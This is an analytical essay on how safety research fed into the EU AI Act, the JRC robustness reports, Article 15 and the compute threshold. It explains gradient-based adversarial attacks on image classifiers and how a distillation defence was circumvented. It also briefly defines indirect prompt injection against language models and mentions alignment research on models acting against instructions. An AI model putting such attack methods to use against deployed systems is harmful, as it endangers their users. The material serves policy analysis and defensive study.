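# Technical safety research cited in the preparation and implementation of the EU AI Act

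## The documents behind the AI Act and what their citations can show

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It prohibits a short list of practices and sets requirements for AI systems that pose a high risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It places separate duties on companies that build general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the law in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it in 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August of that year. The Commission describes it on its *AI Act* page as the first legal framework on AI anywhere.

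The documents surrounding the Act include expert guidelines, a consultation paper, an impact assessment, scientific reports, official guidance and a code of practice. Some cite the research their writers used, while others state rules without citing any. Technical safety research, which studies how AI systems fail, how attackers exploit them and how testers can measure the systems' capabilities, is relevant to all of these documents. However, a footnote in an impact assessment is much stronger evidence of what the drafters had read than a clause in a law that cites no sources.

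### From ethics guidelines to a legal proposal

In June 2018 the Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and asked it to write ethics guidelines and recommendations on policy and investment (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). The group had 52 members. Its December 2018 draft of the guidelines drew more than 500 comments, and it published the final text, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (High-Level Expert Group on AI, 2019), on 8 April 2019. The group asked that AI be lawful, ethical and robust, and set out requirements under seven headings, which cover robustness, fairness, transparency, privacy, human oversight, accountability and the effects of AI on society and the environment.

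Several of these headings are also the names of research fields. Researchers had worked on robustness, transparency and fairness in machine learning for years before 2019, so the headings alone do not identify any particular paper. Guidelines of this kind record what a committee could agree on. Members may add footnotes, but they are not expected to document the research behind each principle. Commission drafters who later wanted authority for a robustness requirement could cite the expert group without naming the underlying research.

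The guidelines also contained an assessment list for companies. More than 350 organisations tested it in the second half of 2019, and the group issued a revised version in July 2020. The Commission concluded from the feedback that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight.

The European Commission used that gap as an argument for legislation in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* of 19 February 2020. A white paper sets out policy options and invites comment before the Commission makes a proposal, and more than 1,250 stakeholders commented on this one. Footnotes in white papers mostly cite earlier policy documents or give the source of a figure. The Commission cited the market-research firm IDC for the growth of the world's data, from 33 zettabytes in 2018 to an expected 175 in 2025, and the consultancy McKinsey for the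 difference between European and North American investment in AI.

In its account of risks to fundamental rights, the Commission cited two technical studies, both on bias. Tolan, Miron, Gómez and Castillo (2019) examined risk assessment in Catalonia's juvenile justice system. The Commission cited it for the claim that algorithms for predicting reoffending "can display gender and racial bias", but the evidence it then described was of differences between women and men and between nationals and foreigners, not between races. It cited Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) for the claim that some facial analysis programs make few errors in determining the gender of lighter-skinned men but many for darker-skinned women. The citation for this second study gives the authors, conference proceedings and page numbers but not the title.

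In the same chapter, the European Commission illustrated safety risks with an autonomous car that wrongly identifies an object on the road and causes an accident. It cited no study, although failures of object recognition were by then a large research subject. It also gave no reference when it listed opacity, complexity, unpredictability and partly autonomous behaviour as features that make it hard to verify compliance with the law. Its treatment of misuse is somewhat inconsistent, since one footnote includes malicious use among the safety issues while another places measures against criminal misuse outside the paper's scope. The Commission thus cited named research on bias but offered only an illustration of technical failure. This difference does not establish that the officials were unaware of the research on robustness. A consultation paper has room for only a few examples, and whoever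 wrote the passage on discrimination may have had two good ones to hand.

On 21 April 2021 the European Commission published its proposal for the Act together with its *Impact Assessment* (2021), staff working document SWD(2021) 84. Commission staff write such assessments to examine whether the EU needs to act and to compare the ways in which it could. The options here ranged from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for all AI applications. Because an impact assessment is meant to justify a choice, it normally includes references, and this one has nineteen footnotes in its first three pages. A missing reference is therefore more significant here than in the white paper, but still not very significant, because staff select evidence for a policy argument rather than survey a field.

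### Two regimes in one law

In the Act as adopted, duties depend on either what someone uses a system for or what a model can do.

The first of these governs high-risk systems. A company that sells software for sorting job applications falls under the high-risk rules because of what the software is used for, whatever technique it employs. Annex III lists such uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, education, biometrics, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and migration. Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a note on the amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Legislators attributed the delay partly to the late arrival of harmonised standards,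 the technical specifications that providers can use to show that a product meets a legal requirement. Much of the technical detail for high-risk systems will therefore be in standards, one step further from both the Act and the research.

Chapter V of the Act covers general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2025, their providers have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. The Act defines systemic risk as a large-scale risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the legislators added a proxy. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic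 steps of a computer. It gives no scientific source for this threshold.

In 2021 the European Commission expected the new law to supply a definition of an AI system, a definition of a high-risk system and common rules for trustworthy AI. The rules on general-purpose models came later, during the negotiations. The 2021 evidence was therefore prepared for a different set of rules and does not contain the reasoning behind the compute threshold for these models.

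Like other EU laws, the Act itself refers to treaties and other legislation in its recitals, the numbered paragraphs that explain the reasons for its articles. The recitals do not normally cite scientific papers.

### Guidance and enforcement, 2025 and 2026

Three kinds of document from 2025 add detail to the rules on general-purpose models. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply. The Commission appointed independent experts from industry, academia and policymaking to lead the work. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, hosts a copy of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* on its website. In an accompanying statement, the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs describe nine months of drafting, several rounds of feedback and "challenging legal constraints". The result is a list of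 commitments in quasi-legal language. Codes of this type seldom have a bibliography, because it would not help signatories know what to do.

In the same year, the Commission issued guidelines to tell companies how it reads the scope of the duties for general-purpose models. The guidelines mainly cite the law they interpret, and any scientific source would be supplementary.

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is the Commission's in-house science service. Between September 2024 and June 2025 it coordinated a pool of outside experts to find practical ways of deciding when a model counts as general-purpose and when it might pose systemic risk. On 14 October 2025 it released six of their studies, on training compute, the categorisation of models, modified models, high-impact capabilities, safety benchmarks and the reach of a model across users. Scientific reports routinely include reference lists,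 so readers can see which research the experts drew on, which they cannot do in the same way for the Code's drafters.

The Joint Research Centre also states that this work informed the Commission's guidelines. That statement is useful evidence, but it comes from the body that organised the studies. The experts finished in June, the guidelines came out in the summer, and the JRC released the collection in October. If the guidelines do not cite one of the six studies, the reason may simply be that it had not yet been published.

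Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these documents by evaluating models, restricting their access to the EU market and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The evaluation unit is small, with 36 people according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A year earlier, the Code's safety chairs had backed a call for 100 people in the unit for AI safety. On 24 August the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

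By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also reports that the AI Office had briefed the Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders, on model capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Such briefings and letters may rest on a great deal of technical work, but outsiders can trace little of it. The series of public documents is also incomplete. A ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent began to apply on 2 December 2026, and the Commission published draft guidelines on it the same day, with comments open until 8 January 2027 (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

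### Four kinds of trace

Research can leave four kinds of trace in papers like these, and they differ in how much they prove.

An **explicit citation** is a named reference in the text, footnotes or bibliography. It shows that the writers knew of the work and were willing to cite it publicly in support of a particular claim, but not that they read it closely, that they represented it correctly or that the policy would have been different without it. The white paper cites the two bias studies explicitly.

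An **intermediary source** is a report, textbook or agency document that drafters cite in place of the research it summarises. The European Commission cited a study by the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg, for its statement that AI could affect a large number of fundamental rights. The impact assessment's explanation of an AI system, in terms of sensors, operational logic and actuators, comes from a 2019 report by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Such a reference shows that research reached the drafters second-hand, but not which of the summarised works mattered to them or whether they read anything beyond the summary.

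An **uncited parallel** is a concept or wording that matches earlier research but carries no reference to it. The 2026 amendments contain a clear case. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a note by the Irish law firm William Fry, lists possible safeguards against prohibited images that the recitals mention, including cleaning the training data, refusal training, output filtering and abuse detection. "Refusal training", which means training a model to decline certain requests, is a term from machine learning, not from earlier product safety law. But the recital doesn't show whether the term came from a paper, a company's submission, a consultant or a newspaper. A parallel is stronger evidence of influence when the shared element is odd or precise, such as an unusual phrase or an exact number, and the research demonstrably came first. A shared word like "robustness" is almost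 no evidence.

A **shared author** is a person who wrote or advised on the official document and also published the research. Obvious candidates are the Code's chairs, whom the Commission chose for their expertise, and the outside experts in the JRC's pool. A shared author makes it implausible that nobody involved in the document knew the research, but doesn't show that the research influenced the text. The chairs drafted with others, worked under legal limits and took comments from the companies that would have to comply, so ideas they favoured may have been rejected.

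Different traces of influence can reinforce each other. If an expert publishes a distinctive definition and then helps draft a code that contains it, coincidence is a poor explanation, even if the code doesn't cite the publication. The case for influence becomes good if dated drafts also show that the definition was added after the expert joined. Few documents in the series allow such a complete reconstruction.

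### What it means to use research

Even a perfect record of citations would not show what purpose the research served for the people who cited it. Carol Weiss, who studied how the United States government uses social research, distinguished ["seven different meanings"] of research use in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), a paper that policy scholars still treat as a starting point. These include solving a defined problem, serving as ammunition in a political dispute, buying time, and slowly changing how people think about an issue. Weiss argued that researchers would be less disappointed with their effect on policy if they understood the different ways in which officials use their work.

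Later writers reduced the seven kinds of use to three. Use is *instrumental* when officials act on a finding in a specific and direct way, *conceptual* when research changes how they understand a problem without determining what they decide, and *symbolic* when they use research to legitimize a position they have already taken.

Research cited for the AI Act would have been used instrumentally if, for example, a study recommended a way of measuring training compute and the Commission wrote that method into its guidelines. The use was conceptual if the work of Buolamwini and Gebru led officials to see facial analysis as a matter of discrimination as well as accuracy. It was symbolic if staff had already decided to regulate facial analysis for other reasons and then looked for a respected paper to cite. The citation would look the same in the last two cases. Because a citation is compatible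 with all three uses, telling them apart takes other evidence, such as successive drafts, minutes, or testimony from the people involved.

Weiss argued in a 1977 article that officials use research more to understand a problem than to solve it. Ideas absorbed this way come to seem like common sense rather than findings, so people don't cite a source for them. Citation counts therefore tend to understate conceptual use.

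*The Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry et al.) reports the criticism that two of the three categories, "conceptual" and "symbolic", are so broad that their validity suffers. Nearly any mention of research could fit one or the other. The three categories are therefore more useful for checking inferences than for classifying each footnote. Before concluding that a cited study shaped the Act, a reader has to rule out that it was cited only for show.

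### Sorting the research

The technical work relevant to these documents falls into nine groups. The right-hand column gives the kind of claim a drafter might cite each group to support.

| Group | What it studies or contains | Typical claim it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning and security | Attacks on learning systems, such as altered inputs or poisoned training data, and defences against them | A system must withstand attempts to manipulate it |
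| Fairness | Differences in errors or outcomes between groups of people, and ways to reduce them | Flawed training data can lead to discrimination |
| Explainability and interpretability | Ways to give reasons for a system's output or to examine its inner workings | Affected people cannot check how a decision came about |
| Safety engineering and verification | Hazard analysis, systematic testing and mathematical proof that a system meets its specification | Providers must find and control risks before sale |
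| Human oversight | How people supervise automated systems, and when they trust them too much | A person must be able to intervene |
| Capability benchmarks and scaling | Standard tests of ability, and how ability grows with data and computing power | Training compute can pick out the most advanced models |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Tests of whether a model can help cause severe harm, for example through cyber attacks or biological weapons | Providers must test for such abilities |
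| Alignment and loss of control | Whether AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, and what happens when they do not | A model could act against human instructions |
| Developers' own safety frameworks | Companies' published rules on which capabilities call for which safeguards | Providers must fix their safeguards in advance |

Developers' frameworks are company policy and only partly research. They need their own row because the Act regulates the companies that write them, so a drafter who borrows from a framework is using a standard written by a company that will have to meet it.

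The count covers works rather than footnotes, so a work that a document cites in three consecutive footnotes is one entry. Each technical work counts once per document, under the claim it supports there. A paper on explanation methods therefore counts under fairness in a document that cites it as proof of bias, but could count under explainability in another. The technical count excludes market statistics and policy papers. Under these rules, the white paper's chapter on risk to fundamental rights has two entries, both under fairness.

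Citation counts are hard to compare across different kinds of document. Ten works cited in a scientific report with a long bibliography may signify less than two in a white paper, where someone had to decide that those two deserved the space. It is safer to compare groups within a single document and to look at which claims its writers chose to support with citations.

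## The Joint Research Centre's reports on high-risk systems

In 2020, the year before the Commission proposed the AI Act, three scientists at its Joint Research Centre (JRC) reviewed research on how machine-learning systems fail and how people can make sense of their outputs. Their report, *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence* (Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez, 2020), was meant to connect this research with the policy debate on trustworthy AI, and it ended with suggestions for standards and certification. The JRC later published reports on technical standards for the Act and on the Act's cybersecurity requirement. All these reports relate to Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. JRC reports do not state Commission policy or automatically become law.

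### The references in the 2020 report

Hamon and colleagues cite 119 works. Of these, 54 are background material, such as laws, national strategies, policy reports and textbooks. The other 65 are technical research, sorted here by the claim they support.

| Group | Works | Main claims they support |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning and security | 38 | Attackers can corrupt training data or design misleading inputs, and defences are incomplete |
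| Explainability and interpretability | 12 | Methods for explaining outputs exist, but researchers do not agree on what an explanation is |
| Protection of training data | 9 | Models can leak the data they learned from, and noise or encryption can limit the leak |
| Safety engineering and verification | 5 | Developers must test on more than one dataset, and mathematical proofs do not yet work for large networks |
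| Alignment and loss of control | 1 | How to design safe autonomous systems is still an open research question |

Research on protecting training data has its own row because it fits none of the nine groups well. A few works could move to another row, but adversarial machine learning would still be by far the largest group. No technical paper supports a claim about fairness or human oversight. The discussion of bias cites reports by the AI Now Institute and AlgorithmWatch, two organisations that study the social effects of automation.

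The Commission's white paper of the same year has the opposite balance, citing research on bias but none for its example of the autonomous car. The JRC's scientists cited the official accident report on a real case from 2018, when a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software had classified the person variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. At least some people inside the Commission were therefore familiar with research on technical failure.

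Among the technical works, Huang and colleagues' *Adversarial machine learning* (2011), Lipton's *The mythos of model interpretability* (2018) and Miller's *Explanation in artificial intelligence* (2019) are cited most often, each in four passages. *Adversarial machine learning* supports, among other things, the claim that an attacker can gradually shift a model's decisions by feeding it new data. Lipton's article supports the point that researchers use "interpretability" in different senses, and Miller's the point that most explanation tools rest on no formal definition of an explanation. Park and Han's guide to evaluating medical AI (2018) supports the recommendation to test systems on data from other times and places. The guide is also cited once as the source of ImageNet, a large image collection, evidently through a numbering mistake.

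*Concrete problems in AI safety*, by Amodei and colleagues (2016), is a well-known alignment paper about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour. Hamon and colleagues cite it once for the general discussion of AI safety and twice in passages about attacks and defences. They also cite a paper by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals when discussing data poisoning. If the cited works were classified by field instead of by the claim they support, the report would have three alignment works instead of one. Hamon and colleagues knew some alignment research but mostly used it to make points about security.

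### How attackers fool a classifier

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a trained model give a wrong output. The standard case is an image classifier, a network that converts a picture's pixels into a score for each possible label. During training, the developer measures the network's error with a loss function, L, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce L. An attacker leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the picture to increase L.

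To do this, the attacker first computes the gradient of L with respect to the pixels, which shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the error. Then the attacker moves every pixel by a small step, α, in the harmful direction:

x_new = x + α · sign(gradient of L at x)

If a pixel's value now differs from the original by more than a fixed limit, ε, the attacker sets it back to that limit so that people will not notice the change. The attacker repeats these steps until the network gives a wrong label. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio call this the basic iterative method. Hamon and colleagues apply it to a photograph of a school bus. The classifier mislabelled the altered picture with high confidence, although they had to magnify the perturbation ten times to make it visible in print.

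Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, whose 2015 paper is also in the reference list, explained why such small changes are enough. Suppose a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total changes by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 inputs. If the weights average 0.01 in absolute value and each input changes by 0.01, the total shifts by about 27, although no single pixel looks different. Neural networks are more complicated, but they are close enough to linear over short distances for the effect to occur.

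An attacker does not need a copy of the model. Papernot and colleagues (2017) showed that an attacker can approximate it with a limited number of well-chosen queries, and examples built for one model often fool another. Other work in the list extends the attacks from digital files to physical objects, such as altered traffic signs.

Hamon and colleagues use distillation to illustrate how a defence can fail. A classifier turns its raw scores, z, into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes the probability of label i proportional to exp(z_i / T). The temperature, T, is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. In 2016 Papernot and colleagues trained a network at a high temperature, used its softened probabilities to train a second network at the same temperature, and then ran the second network at T = 1. The second network had learned to produce very large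 scores, so at the lower temperature its probabilities were almost exactly 0 or 1. The gradient nearly vanished, and an attacker who relied on it could no longer tell how to change the pixels.

But the defence had left the network's weak points in place and only hidden the signal that attackers used to find them. Carlini and Wagner scaled the scores back down before computing the gradient, and their attack worked. Papernot and McDaniel responded with an extended version of the defence in 2017. The JRC's scientists expected attackers and defenders to keep responding to each other in this way, as they have for decades in ordinary cybersecurity.

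A mathematical proof that no small change can alter the label would be a more lasting solution. The report describes several methods that attempt such a proof for inputs close to a known one. They cannot cover all possible inputs, because there are infinitely many, and in 2020 they did not scale to large networks. Training on adversarial examples also helps, but according to the report, security measures of this kind would probably reduce a model's ordinary performance. These findings are a problem for any law that requires security against such attacks, because nobody could guarantee it at the level of the model.

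### How to explain a prediction

The same report describes methods for explaining what a model has done. One of them, LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), treats the model as a closed box and builds a simpler model that imitates it near a single input. Hamon and colleagues show a photograph that a classifier had correctly labelled as a squirrel, in which LIME highlights the area around the animal's head.

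To produce such a picture, the program divides the photograph into patches and makes many copies in which it hides a random selection of them. It sends each copy, z, to the classifier and records the probability, f(z), that the classifier gives to "squirrel". It then looks for a linear model, g, that assigns one weight to each patch and predicts these probabilities as closely as possible. Copies that resemble the original count more. In mathematical terms, the program minimises the sum of

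π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

over all copies, where π(z) is larger the closer the copy is to the original, and it adds a penalty for using too many patches. The patches with the largest positive weights are the explanation. If hiding the head usually lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.2 while hiding the background changes little, the head receives a large weight.

But the user sees a description of g, which can differ from the classifier in important ways. A classifier may recognise a squirrel by either its head or its tail, but a model that only adds up weights cannot represent that either-or rule. Hiding patches also produces unnatural pictures, and the classifier's response to them may reveal little about how it classifies ordinary ones. Because the program chooses the patches at random, two runs can give different explanations of the same decision.

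A counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the result to change, has other weaknesses. In the JRC's example, a university's system refuses a student a scholarship. One of its explanations is that the student would have succeeded with a mathematics score above 11 and a class average in physics below 11. The student already has 12 in mathematics, so only the other students' physics results would have to change. The explanation may describe the system's rule correctly, but it is useless as advice.

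The 2020 report nevertheless recommended "explainability-by-design" for systems that could harm fundamental rights. The JRC was more cautious three years later. In *AI Watch*, Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) examined eight documents from the IEEE, an international engineering association that also writes standards, to see whether European standards could draw on them. Two of the authors, Songül Tolan and Emilia Gómez, had also co-written the study of juvenile justice in Catalonia that the white paper cited.

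They concluded that few explanation methods were ready for standardisation. An explanation might misrepresent the decision process, vary between runs, be hard to understand or make people trust the system too readily. They criticised a draft international specification on explainability for not discussing how mature its methods were or comparing their known limitations. They read Articles 13 and 14 of the proposed Act, on transparency and human oversight, as not requiring every high-risk system to be explainable in the technical sense. Documentation, a good user interface and well-calibrated confidence scores could also help people interpret an output. They thought explanation methods were more immediately useful to developers, who could use them to find faults and test robustness under Article 15.

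This seems a sensible response to the research, though it also sets a lower standard. A confidence score can show the person overseeing the system that an output is doubtful, but it does not give a rejected job applicant a reason for the decision. The report's reference list takes up one page, and its chapter on explainability discusses the limitations mainly through the draft standards, so the underlying research reaches the standards committees second-hand.

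### The attack list in Article 15

The 2020 report's clearest link to the Act is in the paragraph on cybersecurity, which requires technical solutions, where appropriate, against a list of weaknesses specific to AI. The Commission's 2021 proposal named three of these weaknesses, and the legislators added others before adopting the Act in 2024.

| Term in Article 15(5) | In the 2021 proposal? | In the 2020 JRC report |
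|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Yes | A heading, supported by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) among others |
| Model poisoning | No | Described as hidden backdoors in reused models, without this term |
| Adversarial examples | Yes | A heading, supported by Szegedy and colleagues (2014) among others |
| Model evasion | No | Absent as a term |
| Confidentiality attacks | No | Covered in a separate section on data leaks, without this term |
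| Model flaws | Yes | A heading, supported by Huang and colleagues (2011) and Amodei and colleagues (2016) |

The three terms in the proposal are the headings under which Hamon and colleagues discuss typical vulnerabilities, in the same order. This is good evidence that the drafters took the list from the JRC, although the Act does not cite it. "Data poisoning" and "adversarial examples" were already common expressions, but "model flaws" was not a usual category in the research. It also fits awkwardly into a list of attacks, because a flaw is something an attacker exploits. The JRC's scientists used the term for inherent weaknesses in the mathematics of learning, and it appeared as the third item in the legal text one year later.

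The match makes the JRC a likely source of the wording, but does not show which document or conversation the drafters took it from. The JRC report grew out of a chapter on cybersecurity in a 2018 JRC book, and the scientists may also have advised the drafters in person. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had also published its own list of attacks before the proposal.

Another similarity is much weaker. The 2020 report notes that a model which keeps learning from new data may behave very differently after a few updates, and raises the question of whether certificates for AI should expire. Under Article 44 of the Act, certificates for high-risk systems expire after at most four or five years, depending on the type of system. But time-limited certificates are common in EU product law, including for medical devices, so the drafters could have included them without the report.

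### Robustness in law and in research

The Act's list of attacks came from researchers' vocabulary, but the Act uses "robustness" more narrowly than they do. In machine learning, the word covers a model's ability to cope with both accidental disturbances and deliberate attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds that the Act separates the two. Article 15(4) covers robustness, meaning resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Article 15(5) covers cybersecurity, which includes resilience to unauthorised third parties who try to exploit a system's vulnerabilities. The Act therefore places what researchers call adversarial robustness under cybersecurity.

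Road signs illustrate the difference between robustness and cybersecurity. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), whom the JRC cites on testing, created a benchmark that adds snow, fog, blur and other disturbances to images. If snow on a stop sign confuses a car's camera, that is a robustness problem. Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put stickers on stop signs to mislead a classifier, which is a cybersecurity problem. An engineer might use similar training methods against both, but the provider would have to document them under different requirements.

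Some cases do not fit clearly into either category. For example, a job applicant might add invisible text to a CV so that the employer's software ranks it higher. This is a typical adversarial attack, but the applicant is entitled to submit a CV and so may not be an "unauthorised" third party under the Act.

Hamon and colleagues had used the broader meaning in 2020, discussing accidental failures and malicious attacks together. By 2024 the JRC had adopted the legal division. Its guidance for standards committees places errors and faults under robustness, and poisoning and evasion under cybersecurity. Technical work thus came to follow the law's division of terms that had originally come from research.

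The Act also regulates systems, while most of the research tests models. A system may contain sensors, ordinary software, access controls and people as well as a model. Nolte and colleagues treat this difference as another obstacle to applying research results to the legal duties. A paper may report that a classifier keeps 60% of its accuracy under a certain attack, but a provider can't determine from that result whether the product containing the classifier complies.

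According to the Joint Research Centre's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), the cybersecurity requirement applies to the AI system as a whole and not directly to its components. A provider should carry out a security risk assessment and combine established security practices with controls specific to AI. A system can comply even if its model remains vulnerable, as long as other measures deal with the risk. For example, a face-recognition model that patterned glasses can fool might be acceptable at a building entrance if visitors must also show a card to a guard.

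Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez, who had earlier described the broken defences, wrote the 2023 report with three colleagues and helped to interpret the legal requirement. Their system-level reading makes it possible to meet the requirement without a perfect defence. However, they acknowledged that this would not always work, and that compliance might not be feasible at all for some high-risk systems based on emerging technologies. It is remarkable that Commission scientists wrote this while the law was still under negotiation, but it was consistent with the research they had reviewed.

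"Accuracy" also has a narrower technical meaning in machine learning, where it is the share of predictions that are correct. This can be a poor guide, because if 1% of patients have a tumour, a program that never detects one is 99% accurate. The 2020 report uses tumour detection to explain that developers have to choose a threshold, and that a low one misses fewer tumours but causes more false alarms. Article 15 requires providers to state the accuracy of their systems and the metrics they used, but does not specify which kind of error matters more.

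### What the standards are expected to settle

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn these general duties into technical instructions. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that such standards create a presumption of conformity, so a provider who follows them has a legal advantage over one who complies another way. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects. Their joint committee now works under a request from 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*.

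The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a short policy brief from 2024, explains what the JRC expected of harmonised standards. It has five references, none of them a research paper: the Act, the Commission's standardisation request, an online seminar, and two earlier JRC reports, including the 2023 study of cybersecurity. A committee member who wants to know why component-level defences "cannot be expected to be perfectly effective" has to look for the evidence in the JRC's own cybersecurity study.

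Ignacio Sanchez co-wrote both the brief and the 2020 report. Tatjana Evas, Antoine-Alexandre André and Thierry Boulangé also co-wrote the brief, and the acknowledgements of the 2023 standards report list them as staff of DG CNECT, the Commission department responsible for the Act. Evas and André also co-wrote the cybersecurity study. Scientists and policy officials were therefore writing together and could share ideas without citing them.

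The brief's main objection to existing international standards is that many of them help an organisation protect its own objectives, while the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A bank could manage its financial and legal exposure well and still use a credit-scoring system that treats applicants unfairly. The Joint Research Centre also wanted standards to contain requirements that assessors can check, because a document with only recommendations cannot give a presumption of conformity.

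According to the brief, standards may not be able to prescribe how to measure robustness for every system, and should instead set criteria for providers to choose metrics and test conditions suited to the intended use. For cybersecurity, standards should require a risk assessment, specific security objectives and tests of whether a system meets them. The brief also calls for close coordination between the standards on cybersecurity, robustness and data quality, which would reduce the practical effect of the legal division that Nolte and colleagues describe.

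The Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, and the JRC wants the standards to guide providers in finding one. This flexibility makes sense because a medical scanner and a program that sorts job applications face different disturbances. But researchers normally state robustness for a particular attack and a particular limit, ε, on how far each input may change. Unless a standard sets limits for particular types of product, the provider will choose the limit that assessors use to judge its system.

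ETSI, the third European standards body, has gone further in naming threats. Its technical specification TS 104 223, which Help Net Security's *13 core principles to strengthen AI cybersecurity* (2025) describes, sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. It covers data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a language model later reads. Article 15 does not name this attack but probably covers it under inputs designed to cause a mistake. The specification brings official terminology closer to that of current research, but a technical specification does not by itself give providers a presumption of conformity.

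The CEN-CENELEC committee has published 18 documents and has 35 in development, according to Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. The five published documents that the portal lists as major include a 2026 standard on quality management for the Act, but none on robustness or cybersecurity. The JRC wanted the standards ready well before August 2026, when the high-risk duties were due to begin, but legislators have since postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

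## The Act's rules on general-purpose models and the Commission's guidelines

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained an early version of Article 15 but no chapter on general-purpose models, and the impact assessment did not compare options for one. Suppliers of "pre-trained models" appeared only in Recital 60, among the third parties who should cooperate with providers of AI systems. The Council and the Parliament developed what became Chapter V during the negotiations. Their papers rarely cite a scientific source, but some of the chapter's wording is distinctive enough to trace.

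### How the chapter entered the Act

The member states were the first to address general-purpose systems. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the Council proposed to leave them out of the Act unless someone used them for a high-risk purpose, according to Open Future's *AI Act and Open Source*, a timeline of the negotiations. In May 2022 the French presidency instead proposed that providers meet some of the high-risk requirements if their systems might be used for high-risk purposes. The Czech presidency kept general-purpose systems in scope but left the details to later implementing acts, which the Commission was to base on "a detailed impact assessment". The Council adopted this version on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Negotiators later wrote duties for models directly into the law and dropped the requirement for an assessment.

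Most outside contributions from this period dealt with responsibility in the supply chain. The Future of Life Institute argued in 2022 that general-purpose systems spread to new uses faster than the EU can legislate. The US government warned that suppliers may be unable to manage a system's risks because they know too little about how customers use it. A 2023 brief from the AI Now Institute, signed by many AI researchers, called for rules on the development stage, when companies choose the data and the design. The signatures gave the brief scientific authority, but its argument concerned who controls what and did not depend on an experiment.

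The Parliament adopted its position in June 2023. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* recounts that Article 28b of that position introduced the term "foundation model" into the legal text. Researchers at Stanford University had coined the term two years earlier. The article also gave providers of foundation models duties regardless of their models' risk category.

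The Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated in joint meetings called trilogues. At the October 2023 meeting, the Commission suggested good practices for all foundation models and further duties for those with a significant impact. One participant told the news service Contexte that "size could be a criterion".

Two weeks later the Spanish presidency proposed measuring size by training compute. The proposal appeared in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note to the member states' ambassadors dated 17 October. The presidency explained that nobody could yet predict or measure the capabilities of the most advanced models, so "researchers" had identified proxies such as compute. It admitted that this proxy came from "very recent research and calculations based solely on large language models", but it didn't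 name the researchers or cite their work.

There are several candidates for the unnamed research. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the eventual deal, points to a July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, *Frontier AI Regulation*, which suggested that regulators could treat any foundation model trained with more than, for example, 10^26 FLOP as potentially dangerous. RCG, which advises policymakers on AI risk, urged the trilogue negotiators to define frontier models by a compute threshold. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

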